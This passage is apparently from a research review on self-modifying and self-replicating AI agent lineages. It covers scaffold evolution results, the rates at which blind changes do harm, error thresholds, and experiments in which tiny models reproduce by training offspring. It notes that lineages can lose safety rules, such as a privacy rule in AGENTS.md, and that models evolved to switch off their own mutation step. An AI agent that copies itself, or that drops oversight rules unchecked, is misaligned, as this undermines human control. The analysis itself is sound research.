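| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Evolving a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving the scaffold didn't beat the simpler methods in either case. Without test results, evolving one scaffold for all tasks lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

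Repeated attempts have to be made afresh on every new task, but copies can inherit an evolved scaffold and keep using it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore also evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, selected among them on another ten and tested the result on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

This is strong evidence that short runs of scaffold evolution can achieve no more than extra attempts would. It is weaker evidence about long runs, because each run here tried only five versions of the scaffold, compared with 80 children in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run. Terminal-Bench may also leave little room for a better scaffold to help. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

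In the sixteen-lineage study, only three evolved agents achieved at least as much coverage in four attempts as their starting agents did in eight. In those lineages, evolution could save money. For example, the Codex agent evolved with HyperAgents on the banking tasks reached 60.8% coverage in four attempts, at about $4.42 per task, while its starting agent reached 56.7% in eight, at $7.86 per task. The evolution cost about $1,176, so it would pay for itself after about 340 tasks. A lineage with many copies could reach that number quickly.

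### Unfamiliar games

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of visual games in which the agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. They let the agent change its scaffold while playing each of the 25 public games, with a budget of 2,000 actions. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline.

| What the agent can change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
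|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic routines | 77.5 | 38.2 |

All three versions started with VISTA, a scaffold designed for such games, and had the same budget. Opus 4.8 scored higher with the last version than with the unchanging scaffold on 19 games, the same on two and lower on four. The models wrote tools that compared successive screens or kept track of routes. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 with the unchanging scaffold to 100 with tools it had written.

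Of these studies, this one comes closest to the experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed. It supports their claim that an agent can do more by writing and keeping tools. But the agents adapted to each game separately, and the researchers took the best score from each run, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tool written for one game would help a copy play the next. The games also give detailed feedback throughout, which makes it easier to tell whether a new tool works.

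The weights still made a large difference. Even after improving its scaffold, GPT-5.6 Terra scored lower than Opus 4.8 did with the unchanging one. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* tests a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a different set of games. The model plays the games, rewrites the scaffold based on the results, and can also rewrite its strategy for making those changes. Reasoning was on while the model rewrote the scaffold and off while it played, both before and after the rewrites. The table gives the average percentage of each game completed.

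| Game | Initial scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid) | 42.0% | 81.3% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Crafter (survival and crafting) | 11.6% | 44.6% |
| MiniHack (small dungeon tasks) | 0.8% | 15.8% |
| NetHack (a full dungeon game) | 0.0% | 0.2% |

In Crafter, much of the improvement came from showing the model information that the initial scaffold had left hidden or unclear, such as what it was carrying and whether it had enough materials to make something. In the puzzle game Baba Is AI, the evolved program calculated paths and left the model to choose where to go. On unseen puzzles, the average score rose from 0.03 to 0.98 for one kind and from 0.18 to 1.00 for another. For a harder kind, which required making things in several steps, it rose from zero to only 0.36.

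The paper attributes the lack of progress on NetHack to limits in both the model's ability and the feedback it receives, but the experiment can't separate the two. An agent that scores zero every time can't tell which changes help, even if a better scaffold exists. The best model on the leaderboard the paper cites completed only 6.8% of NetHack, so the game is hard for much stronger models too. But a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean the weights are at their limit, since the MiniHack score started at 0.8% and rose to 15.8%.

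These gains may overstate what evolution would add to a normal agent. Switching off reasoning lowered the starting scores, and the evolved scaffolds may have partly replaced the reasoning the model would otherwise have done itself. The experiment also did not compare evolution with repeated attempts at equal cost.

### Strong and medium models

When an agent has to build its own scaffold, the quality of its model affects both how well it designs the scaffold and how well it uses it. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) compares agents that design their own improvement process with agents that follow a prescribed one. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the self-designed process did better than the prescribed ones with a strong model but worse with a medium one. They consider this consistent with their argument, because a new scaffold can help only as far as the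 model allows.

The result could also just mean that the medium model was a poor designer. Qian and colleagues showed that GPT-5.4-mini did much better with a scaffold written by GPT-5.5 than with one it wrote itself. A model that designs scaffolds poorly may therefore stop well below what its weights could do with a better one. A lineage that has to rely on its own model is held to this lower limit, but a single useful file from outside could raise it.

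Xue and Yang also examined the written skills that the two kinds of process produced in eight settings. The self-designed process made larger edits, changed more sections and revised its work more often. Yet in seven of the settings, agents using the two final skills had the same result, pass or fail, on at least 78% of the tasks. We would expect this if both had approached a limit set by the weights, but it could equally happen because many of the tasks were easy or impossible for that model with either skill.

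### One model, several scores

Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also show how far a single score can fall below what a model's weights make possible. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex without letting it change the scaffold, it scored 4.6. The same weights reached 38.2 once the model could improve VISTA.

Similar scores in two very different scaffolds can also be a misleading sign that a model's weights have reached their limit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and 43.3 in the unchanging version of VISTA, but it reached 77.5 by changing VISTA. That score is a lower bound on what the weights can do, because another scaffold might do better.

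## How often a blind change does harm

An agent can approach a limit set by its model only if useful changes to its files outlast harmful ones. In most of the successful experiments, a model proposed changes after reading about failures, and tests rejected many of the bad changes. But a file can also change blindly, with nothing steering the change towards a useful result.

Biologists describe the possible outcomes with a distribution of fitness effects, which gives the shares of changes that are lethal, harmful, neutral and beneficial. If w measures success, the effect of a change is

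s = (w of the copy − w of the parent) / (w of the parent).

A beneficial change has a positive s, a harmful change has a negative s, and a neutral change has no measurable effect. A lethal change stops the copy from running or from copying itself, as some copying errors did in Hintze's self-replicating models.

The average effect also depends on how large the gains and losses are. Suppose that out of 100 random changes, 5 are lethal, 35 lower the agent's success by 2%, 50 do nothing and 10 raise it by 4%. The small losses and the gains together lower the average by 0.3%, and the lethal changes lower it by another 5%.

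### Why there is no single rate

The same accident has different effects in different channels. A missing letter in a prompt is usually harmless, but a missing bracket in the control code can stop the agent from starting.

The chance of harm also depends on the size of the change and the quality of the parent. Suppose an agent works best with a limit of seven retries, and its success falls steadily as the limit moves away from seven in either direction. If the parent's limit is five, a random change of one step has an even chance of helping. A change of more than four steps always does harm, because an increase lands further above seven than five is below it, and a decrease moves the limit further from seven. If the parent's limit is already seven, every change does harm. Better parents therefore tend to have fewer beneficial changes available.

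An agent also does many kinds of work. Losing a note about one supplier's date format ruins only that supplier's invoices, so the loss would look neutral in a test without them.

Small effects are hard to detect even with the right tasks. If an agent succeeds half the time and we give the old and new versions 100 attempts each, chance alone typically moves the difference between them by about seven percentage points. A real loss of two points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Each version would need about 5,000 attempts for that loss to be twice the typical chance difference. Many changes that appear neutral in a study could therefore be slightly harmful.

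### The pattern in biology

Biologists have generally found that harmful mutations are common and beneficial ones are rare. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists estimates for eight organisms. The harmful share ranges from 45% in a single-celled alga to 72% in a virus that infects bacteria, and the beneficial share is between 3% and 5%. Most of the remaining mutations are neutral. Spiro took these shares from published summaries because results for individual mutations were available for only two of the organisms. The two viruses have the highest harmful shares, and Spiro suggests that this is because nearly every part of their short genomes has a function.

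### Rewording a prompt

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) altered programming problems and checked whether ten models still solved them. They used the 164 problems of HumanEval, each with a function name and a short description, and 1,055 longer contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini wrote three new versions of nearly every problem. One had vaguer wording, such as "arrange" instead of "sort", and less informative variable names. Another left out one requirement, and the third had typing and formatting errors. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the result didn't depend on random sampling.

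Typing and formatting errors lowered average success by only 1.5 points on HumanEval and 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval, vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 points and a missing requirement by 11.8, but on LiveCodeBench neither lowered it by even one point.

The averages on LiveCodeBench are small because many changes in opposite directions largely offset each other. A breakage is a problem that a model solved before the rewording and failed afterwards, and a repair is the reverse. With vaguer wording, there were 0.40 repairs per breakage on HumanEval and 0.99 on LiveCodeBench. With a missing requirement, there were 0.20 on HumanEval and 0.89 on LiveCodeBench. These figures are averages of the ten models' separate ratios. Adding up all the repairs and breakages before calculating the ratio lowers the 0.89 to 0.76.

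Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated information. A LiveCodeBench problem typically includes a full description, constraints, the input format and several worked examples, so a model can often recover what one part leaves out. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", the sum has no minimum, because the integers could be negative. But one example gives the answer 3 for n = 2 and k = 6, which suggests the numbers 1 and 2. HumanEval descriptions average only 231 characters and offer fewer such clues.

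The models' starting scores probably explain more of the difference. A rewording can break only problems the model had solved and repair only those it had failed. On average, the models originally solved 73% of HumanEval and 24% of LiveCodeBench. Combining these scores with the numbers of repairs and breakages gives the following rates.

| Rewording | Benchmark | Solved problems that broke | Failed problems that got repaired |
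|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | HumanEval | 16% | 18% |
| Vaguer wording | LiveCodeBench | 17% | 5% |
| One requirement missing | HumanEval | 20% | 11% |
| One requirement missing | LiveCodeBench | 15% | 4% |

Vaguer wording broke about one solved problem in six on both benchmarks. Repairs kept up with breakages on LiveCodeBench mainly because the models had failed about three problems for every one they had solved, which left many more to repair. When a requirement was missing, fewer solved problems broke on LiveCodeBench, so the repeated information may have helped. It may also have helped with vaguer wording, if solutions to the harder contest problems were more fragile to begin with.

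Some repairs may have happened because the original wording misled the model. In one problem, the program must find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network without loops. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path through the network. One model subtracted the longest single road instead. Without the line limiting road lengths, it correctly subtracted the longest path. Akli and colleagues think the limit, next to a warning about very large numbers, had pointed the model towards the wrong method.

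They also found 69 LiveCodeBench problems that at least two models solved only after the wording became vaguer, and they take this as evidence that the original wording was at fault. Chance could account for most of these. Counting each model separately, there were 411 such repairs, and if they had fallen at random across the 1,055 problems, about 62 problems would have had two or more. Faulty wording may still explain a few, since 15 problems had at least three repairs, compared with about eight expected by chance.

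These rates don't carry over directly to system prompts. Akli and colleagues changed the description of one task at a time, while a line in AGENTS.md applies to everything the agent does and could break some tasks while repairing others. GPT-5-mini also had instructions to make the text vaguer or remove information, so the rewordings weren't random. The trivia in the reverse GEPA experiment did much more damage, but that method had searched for harmful sentences.

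### Random edits to programs

Programs have a reputation for failing after the slightest change. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested this on 22 programs, including 14 in practical use. They copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements, and did the same with single instructions in the programs' assembly code, a lower-level form. They changed only code that the tests actually ran, since an edit anywhere else would pass automatically. Their measure was

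robustness = (altered programs that compile and pass every test) / (all altered programs).

On average, 36.8% of random edits did no damage that the tests could detect, and the share was at least 21.2% for every program. The remaining 63% or so either stopped the program from compiling or made it fail a test.

An extra experiment on bubble sort, a simple program that puts numbers in order, gives a rough idea of how many edits are lethal. Of the altered versions, 84.8% compiled and ran without crashing, and about 27% also passed tests of their output. So roughly 15% of the edits were lethal, meaning the program failed to compile or crashed, 58% left a program that ran but gave wrong results, and 27% were neutral. For an agent, edits of the second kind could produce copies that start normally but do their work badly.

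Passing the tests is weak evidence that an edit is harmless, because the tests may not detect the damage. The share of edits that pass can also depend heavily on which tests the researchers use. For oggenc, a program that compresses audio, 22.1% of edits to the assembly code passed one set of tests and 72.3% passed another. An edit can also make a program run more slowly or use more memory without causing it to fail any test of its output.

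Weak tests don't explain all of the robustness, though. There are usually many ways to write a correct program, and a random edit sometimes turns one into another. The tests for four sorting programs ran every statement and every instruction, and between 21% and 30% of edits still passed. Schulte and colleagues also checked 35 surviving versions of bubble sort by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did unnecessary work.

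The tests couldn't show whether an edit was beneficial, because the original program already passed all of them. Schulte and colleagues therefore planted bugs in 11 programs and, for each program, held back a test that the bug made it fail. They then generated 5,000 altered versions of each program that still passed the other tests. For eight of the programs, at least one version also passed the held-back test. Blind edits can therefore fix faults that nobody has noticed, although the success rate may be as low as one in 5,000.

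Neutral edits can also take a program a long way from its original form. Schulte and colleagues made 250 successive neutral edits to a sorting program of 175 lines of assembly code. The resulting versions tolerated further random edits better than the original, even when the program wasn't allowed to grow. This worked because they tested every version and discarded the ones that failed. An agent that changes its control code without tests would also keep the versions that failed.

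### Removing parts of a design

Larger changes to a system often remove or replace a whole component. Researchers do this in ablation experiments to find out what each component contributes. Spiro collected 935 ablations of neural networks from 161 publications. Of the 568 that removed a component, 68% lowered performance, 19% had no effect and 13% raised it. Another 213 changed a hyperparameter, a setting the designer chooses, such as the number of layers. Of these, 51% were harmful and 32% neutral, which leaves about 17% beneficial.

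This suggests that changing a setting is safer than removing a component. But replacing a component with a simpler one did harm in 72% of 154 ablations, slightly more often than removing it. The size of a change, at least when judged by its type, therefore doesn't reliably predict harm.

Researchers chose these changes, often to show that each part of a finished design is useful, so the ablations are not a random sample of possible changes. During development, they probably dropped parts that didn't help, which makes removals look more harmful than they would be in a design that nobody had cleaned up. An agent that has been adding unused tools and routines for months could lose many of them without any effect.

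The beneficial share also depended on how Spiro collected the data. None of the 140 ablations that Spiro collected by hand improved performance, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that Claude Sonnet extracted. Spiro attributes the difference to the hand-collected set containing only removals. Extraction errors could also contribute, for example if Sonnet misread a higher error rate as a better score.

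Spiro argues that the beneficial share of 13% is higher than in biology because engineers direct their search towards improvements. That would make sense if researchers removed components to improve the system. When they remove a component to show that it matters, they expect the system to get worse, so we can't use the difference from biology to measure how much directed search helps.

### Random noise in a model's weights

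An adapter is the only inherited file that changes the weights an agent effectively uses. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested what happens when the changes to the weights are random. They computed

θ′ = θ + σε,

where ε contains an independent random number for each weight and σ sets the size of the noise. They made 500 altered versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models, all with σ = 0.005. With half a billion parameters, none of the versions matched the original model on GSM8K, the school-level word problems. With 32 billion, 64% matched or beat it. On Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

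These shares include neutral changes. If noise changed a few answers at random, and each change was as likely to produce a right answer as a wrong one, slightly more than half of the altered models would match or beat the original. The figures of 60% and 64% are therefore better evidence that large models tolerate this much noise than that most noise improves them. But some of the changes do seem to help, because Gan and Isola also found that larger models had a larger share of versions that gained at least five points.

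How often a blind change does harm also depends on the size of the noise. Very small noise leaves every answer the same, and enough noise would destroy any model. Gan and Isola used one noise size, σ, for this comparison, so part of the difference between small and large models could be that the same noise disturbs a large model less.

The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. In tests on mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, this specialisation increased with model size. A change that helps on one benchmark could therefore harm an agent's work overall.

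What the model learned in training also affects whether noise can help. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves, then asked them to continue a straight line. For an untrained network, noise had almost no effect on the shape of its continuation. When a network had trained on several kinds of curve, some noisy versions continued the line better than the original. When it had trained only on straight lines, its continuation was already nearly perfect, and noise did not improve it.

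Gan and Isola generated thousands of noisy models, kept the 50 that did best on 200 example questions, and combined their answers by vote to make use of the changes that helped. This raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K by about 31 points when a strict checker of answer formats was used. Nineteen of those points came from putting correct answers into the required format and only 12 from solving more problems.

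Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but got similar ones without changing any weights. They gave each version of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then selected the best versions and had them vote as before. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, while noise in the weights raised it to 74.7% with the same number of versions. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

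Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having varied answers to choose from. On Countdown, the same model scored 66.6% alone and 92.1% with voting over ordinary random samples, which is about the same as voting with noisy weights. A copy that inherits one noisy set of weights can't combine its answers with those of other versions, and Gan and Isola found that the single best version did much worse than the group of 50. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that some random changes make individual models better.

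Picking the best of many random changes also makes them look better than they are. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers generated 300 noisy versions of each of 18 models at several noise levels and kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of GSM8K problems. On new problems, an average of only 20% of the selected versions still did better than the original model. For six of the models, none of the selected versions did.

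A training method can use random changes even when few of them help. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with billions of parameters using evolution strategies, a method that generates many noisy versions of a model, scores them, and moves the weights towards the noise in the better versions. Even if every version does worse than the original, the scores can still indicate a useful direction if some versions do less badly than others. We therefore can't infer from the method's success how often a single random change helps.

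All these experiments added noise to the model's own weights or token preferences, not to an adapter. The mutated adapters in *PopuLoRA* provide little evidence of how often a blind change does harm, because its developers had kept only the kinds of mutation that did well after further training.

### Edits that a model proposes

A model that rewrites a program can avoid many of the errors that random edits cause, because its edits can follow the language's grammar and be chosen for a reason. They can still do serious damage, as the many failed child agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine show.

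*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 10,000 edits from 121 runs of four systems, including GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. In each run, a language model repeatedly revised a program for a mathematical or programming problem. Another model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types, and the researchers compared how often each type raised the program's score.

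| Type of edit | Odds ratio for a higher score | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Using an outside software library | 3.58 | 104 |
| Making the program more efficient | 1.61 | 464 |
| Changing the overall method | 1.55 | 1,075 |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If other edits raised the score 20% of the time, an odds ratio of 3.58 would mean that edits adding an outside library raised it about 47% of the time. For the other two types, the figure would be 28% or 29%. Edits that added a library made up only about 1% of all edits and were the only type that the model and human checkers didn't label consistently. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings.

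Adjusting settings can still be worthwhile with a systematic search. Pelleriti and colleagues tuned the settings of 36 programs taken from the middle of runs, using a standard optimisation method with 24 evaluations per program. The tuned version did better in 22 cases, the same in 8 and worse in 6. A single adjustment would succeed less often, because each of these results came from trying many.

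The models spent much of their effort undoing earlier work. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The model typically restored a line five rounds after deleting it. Chance also seems to play a large part in the successes. When the researchers gave a model the exact prompt that had produced a record score, its new attempts typically reached only 76% of that score.

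Some improvements depended on which tests the researchers used. On one programming contest problem, a program that ShinkaEvolve had improved on the public tests lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones. OpenEvolve, another of the four systems, gained 1,606 points on the same problem. An edit can therefore raise the score used for selection and still make the program worse.

A model's edits may also give selection little variety to work with. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite change short programs that steer an agent around a grid. They tried 50 wordings of the request on each of three starting programs, which gave 150 chains of 300 changes each. They applied no selection, accepting every valid program and sending invalid ones back to the model for correction.

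Gurkan and colleagues counted two programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as turning left instead of right. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps, and the median was about ten. In many chains, the model ended up switching back and forth between a few programs. When they instead replaced randomly chosen parts of the programs with random code, they got about 143 structures per chain.

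The wording of the request made a large difference. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 structures, about as many as random replacement, while asking for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. The number also varied by model, from as few as one structure for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning. The model comparison is less reliable than the prompt comparison because it had only one chain for each model and wording.

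Gurkan and colleagues didn't run the programs to see how well they worked, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model's changes did less harm than random ones. A model that keeps returning to familiar programs may avoid many bad ones, but it may also miss an unusual program that would have worked better. Selection might make the model explore more widely, but the experiment didn't include it.

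### Estimates for each channel

None of these studies made blind changes to a working agent's files and counted how many did harm. The nearest evidence comes from other texts, programs and weights. It also covers changes only one at a time, and changes that are harmless separately can do damage together.

| Channel | Nearest evidence on blind changes | Result | Direct measurement on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
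| System prompt | Vaguer or incomplete programming problems (Akli and colleagues) | 15–20% of solved problems broke, and 4–18% of failed ones got repaired | None found |
| Memory files | None | Unknown | None found |
| Control code | Random edits to ordinary programs (Schulte and colleagues) | About 63% failed to compile or failed a test | None found |
| Control code, larger changes | Components removed from neural networks (Spiro) | 68% harmful, but researchers chose what to remove | None found |
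| Tool library | Random edits to ordinary programs, for stored code only (Schulte and colleagues) | About 63% failed to compile or failed a test; unknown for written skills | None found |
| Low-rank fine-tune | Noise in all of a model's weights (Gan and Isola) | 100% scored lower on GSM8K in the smallest model, 36% in the largest | None found |

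## What harmful changes do to a lineage

If an agent's files change in a harmful way, every later copy inherits the change, and each generation can add more. Whether the damage builds up depends on how often the files change and on whether damaged copies are copied less often than intact ones.

### Mutation load and the error threshold

Biologists call the amount by which harmful mutations lower a population's average number of offspring its mutation load. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that a population can bear only a limited load. Above an error rate called the error threshold, copying errors destroy the best version of a genome faster than it can reproduce, and selection can no longer keep it in the population.

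Suppose an agent needs 100 instructions, and its model writes out the whole list again for every new copy. If the model spoils each instruction with probability u = 1%, the share of copies with all L = 100 instructions intact is

Q = (1 − u)ᴸ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Without selection, 13% of the lists are still intact after two rewritings and fewer than 1% after five. Now suppose that intact agents leave a times as many copies as damaged ones. The intact group holds its place only if

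aQ > 1,

so a has to be more than 1/0.37, or about 2.7. If intact agents left only twice as many copies, the longest list they could maintain would have 68 instructions.

Even in a population just above the threshold, few copies are intact. Their share settles at (aQ − 1)/(a − 1), which is 5% for a = 3. Such a population leaves 37% as many copies as it would if every member were intact, so its mutation load is 63%.

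The calculation assumes that losing one instruction does as much damage as losing several, and that nothing restores a lost one. But many real instructions hardly matter, and an agent with a backup could restore the whole list. So the figure of 2.7 illustrates the threshold but is not an estimate for any real agent.

A program that copies the file character by character makes Q equal to 1. Intact copies then persist even without an advantage. But the copies are also identical, so selection has no variation to act on unless something else changes the file.

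Chance can preserve harmful changes too. As a rule of thumb, selection reliably removes a change only if it reduces the number of offspring by a fraction larger than one divided by the population size. In a lineage of 50 agents, that limit is 2%, so a change that reduces offspring by 1% could spread by chance.

### Testing changes before keeping them

Even if most changes do harm, a lineage can improve by testing each one and keeping the parent when nothing better turns up. If 2% of changes help, the chance that 50 tested variants include at least one helpful change is

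1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each variant has a 2% chance of being an improvement, the chance that at least one of 100 variants is an improvement is 87%. If the test makes no mistakes, the harmful variants only take up testing time. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved even though nearly half of its children could no longer edit code.

Real tests accept some harmful changes. When harmful changes are much more common than helpful ones, even a test with a low error rate can accept more harmful changes than helpful ones. Suppose 70% of changes are harmful, 2% are helpful and the rest have no effect. If the test accepts 5% of the harmful changes and 80% of the helpful ones, then out of 1,000 changes it accepts 35 harmful ones and 16 helpful ones.

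| Effect of the change | Number in 1,000 changes | Number the test accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 700 | 35 |
| Helpful | 20 | 16 |

Of the 51 accepted changes that have an effect, 35 (about 69%) are harmful. The test rejected 95% of the harmful changes, but they outnumbered the helpful ones 35 to 1 before testing. To accept no more harmful changes than helpful ones, the test would have to reject at least 97.7% of the harmful ones.

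The lineage could still improve if the average gain is more than about 2.2 times the average accepted loss. This is plausible, because a test catches large losses more easily than small ones.

Testing every accepted change a second time would lower the share of harmful changes from 69% to about 12%, provided the two tests' errors are independent. Repeating the same tasks would filter out some changes that passed by luck, but not those that suit these tasks and do harm elsewhere, because they would pass again. The percentages in this example are invented.

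### Models that reproduce by training their offspring

Hintze observed harmful changes over many generations in very small language models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each model has memorised a Python program that serves as its genome, and writes it out when prompted. A closed test environment draws each character at random from the model's probabilities, so the copy sometimes contains an error. The environment then runs the copy, which builds a new network and trains it to write the same text, including any errors.

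The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and produced a model with 1,185,409 parameters. Hintze followed it for three generations and drew 20 offspring in each. Of these 60, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 all contained substituted characters, and none could reproduce. Nearly the whole genome was program code, where almost any error is lethal. One error changed the name under which the program saved the new model, so the environment couldn't find it.

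Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the program ignores, to see whether descendants inherit an error that does no harm. One offspring had "evs." in place of the word "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

### Selection for accurate copying

Hintze then built a deliberately poor copier, with about 27,000 parameters and a learning rate so low that only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome had 48 comment lines that together determined settings such as the learning rate and the size of the network. An error in one of these lines raised or lowered a setting slightly and couldn't crash the program.

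A population of 100 such models evolved for 16 generations. Every model had the same amount of compute, which went first to its own training and then to its offspring. The original had enough compute for 24 offspring, of which on average only 1.3 were exact copies, so the population started close to its error threshold. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. By the last generation, 88 could, and on average 92% of their offspring were exact copies.

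Two errors account for the improvement. Each deleted the line break between two of the comment lines, which disabled both lines. The first error made the network wider, and the second raised the learning rate. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both errors. This was only one population, but it shows that damage to a text can make it work better.

An earlier population started from the same genome but competed on speed alone. One mutant had lost its settings and barely trained its network, which made it very fast. In generation 17, the mutant supplied 99 of the 100 parents. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Because selection depended only on speed and not on whether the copies worked, it had favoured a lethal change.

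### Text that selection ignores

Three further experiments each followed a single lineage. The best child always replaced its parent, even if the child was worse. Each genome carried some extra content.

| Extra content | Did selection reward it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A short story | No | It shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, and its meaning drifted steadily |
| 100 questions with answers | No | 26 lines changed in 300 steps, and the model then answered 84 questions correctly |
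| 64 letters that control a simple game | Yes | The score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps |

The story decayed at random, but selection also favoured a shorter one, because that lineage was rewarded for copying accurately with few resources, and a shorter story reduced the resources needed for every copy. The lineage cut its resource use per copy more than 20,000-fold and lost its attention layer in the process, since a network can memorise one fixed text without attention.

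In the game, the player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. This lineage adapted because its training program was designed to vary the 64 letters, about four per offspring, and leave the rest of the genome unchanged. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were identical to their parent outside those letters. An ordinary program that mutated the same letters did equally well, so the language model gave the search no advantage.

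Even this lineage deteriorated in ways that selection didn't act on. At step 2, an error in the code roughly doubled the resources needed to make a copy. At step 97, the part that varied the letters changed itself and could no longer produce three of the twelve letters it needed to choose from.

An agent's files could lose content that selection doesn't reward in the same way. Suppose AGENTS.md contains a rule to keep customers' data private, and someone chooses which agents to copy only by how many tasks they finish. An agent that loses the rule finishes no fewer tasks, and may finish slightly more because its prompt is shorter. Exact copying protects the rule only until a person or a model edits the file.

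### Mutating weights directly

In another set of experiments, the weights were the genome. Each model had 10,761 weights and wrote a program that copied those weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the model's child. The program's text also contained letters that controlled the block game, and models with better scores had more children. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

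At the highest rate, about one weight changed per copy, and most of the populations died out. Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them. Program code made up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 bytes, so most mutations that changed the text damaged the code.

Adaptation was slight at every rate. The original model handled 50% of the game's trials correctly, and its working descendants averaged only 57% to 60%. The same kind of random change affected both the copying program and the game letters, so a population couldn't vary its play without risking its ability to reproduce.

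Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate stopped mutating. In all of them, the models came to write the same two extra characters into the line that mutates the weights, which turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program copied the weights exactly. Models with this defect took over because none of their children had a lethal mutation. Hintze also tried to prevent this by barring any child identical to its parent from reproducing. All 80 populations under this rule died out.

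### Losses when a parent teaches its child

A larger model stores far more than fits in a genome, so a child built from scratch has to learn from its parent's output. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The child started with random weights and trained on text sampled from the parent, with the parent's full next-token probabilities as the target. It also trained regularly on the genome.

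The child copied the genome well. When it was trained on about a billion tokens of text or more, most of its offspring worked, and many were exact copies. But it learned much less of what its parent knew. After two billion tokens, its margin over random guessing on seven benchmarks was about a third of its parent's. For example, if the parent scored 60% on four-option questions, such a child would score about 37%.

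It is unclear whether more training would help much, because a curve that levels off at 41% of the parent's margin fits the results no better than a straight line. The child kept more of the facts its parent was most confident about, and it matched its parent least on text unlike what the parent tends to generate. Hintze measured only one generation of this kind but expects each further generation to lose more.

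A lineage with fixed weights avoids this loss by copying the weight file or calling the same provider's model. It would face a similar loss if it replaced its model with one trained on the lineage's own output.

### From tiny models to large agents

We can learn little about agents from the rates in these experiments. A model with a million parameters or fewer that has memorised one program can't detect an error in it, whereas a large model can often recover the meaning of a damaged sentence in a prompt or note. Large models can also write such genomes themselves, but none of the models small enough to reproduce by teaching could. The smallest that succeeded had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

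The effects of selection should carry over better, because they don't depend on how clever the individual agent is. Content that doesn't affect reproduction can disappear in any lineage whose files change. A poorly chosen measure of success can favour a broken agent, whatever its size. Large agents might repair some of this damage, but only if they have an earlier version or another source for comparison.

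### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao use their two-action model to compare how quickly a population recovers after its environment changes. A lineage does best when f, the share that takes the first action, equals s, the probability that this action is right. In their main example, s jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 starts in a lineage with f = 0.6, and the rest start in lineages with f = 0.4.

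Under selection alone, each lineage keeps its f, and the rare lineage has to outgrow the others. With inherited learning, the others also close a fixed fraction λ of the gap in every generation:

f′ = f + λ(s − f).

With self-directed search, each of n variants closes a random fraction of the gap, up to ρ. An evaluator keeps the best one, which then learns as before. The table gives the average time until only 1% of the initial loss in growth remains, for λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5.

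| Mechanism | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Inherited learning | 22 |
| Search with one variant | 6.2 |
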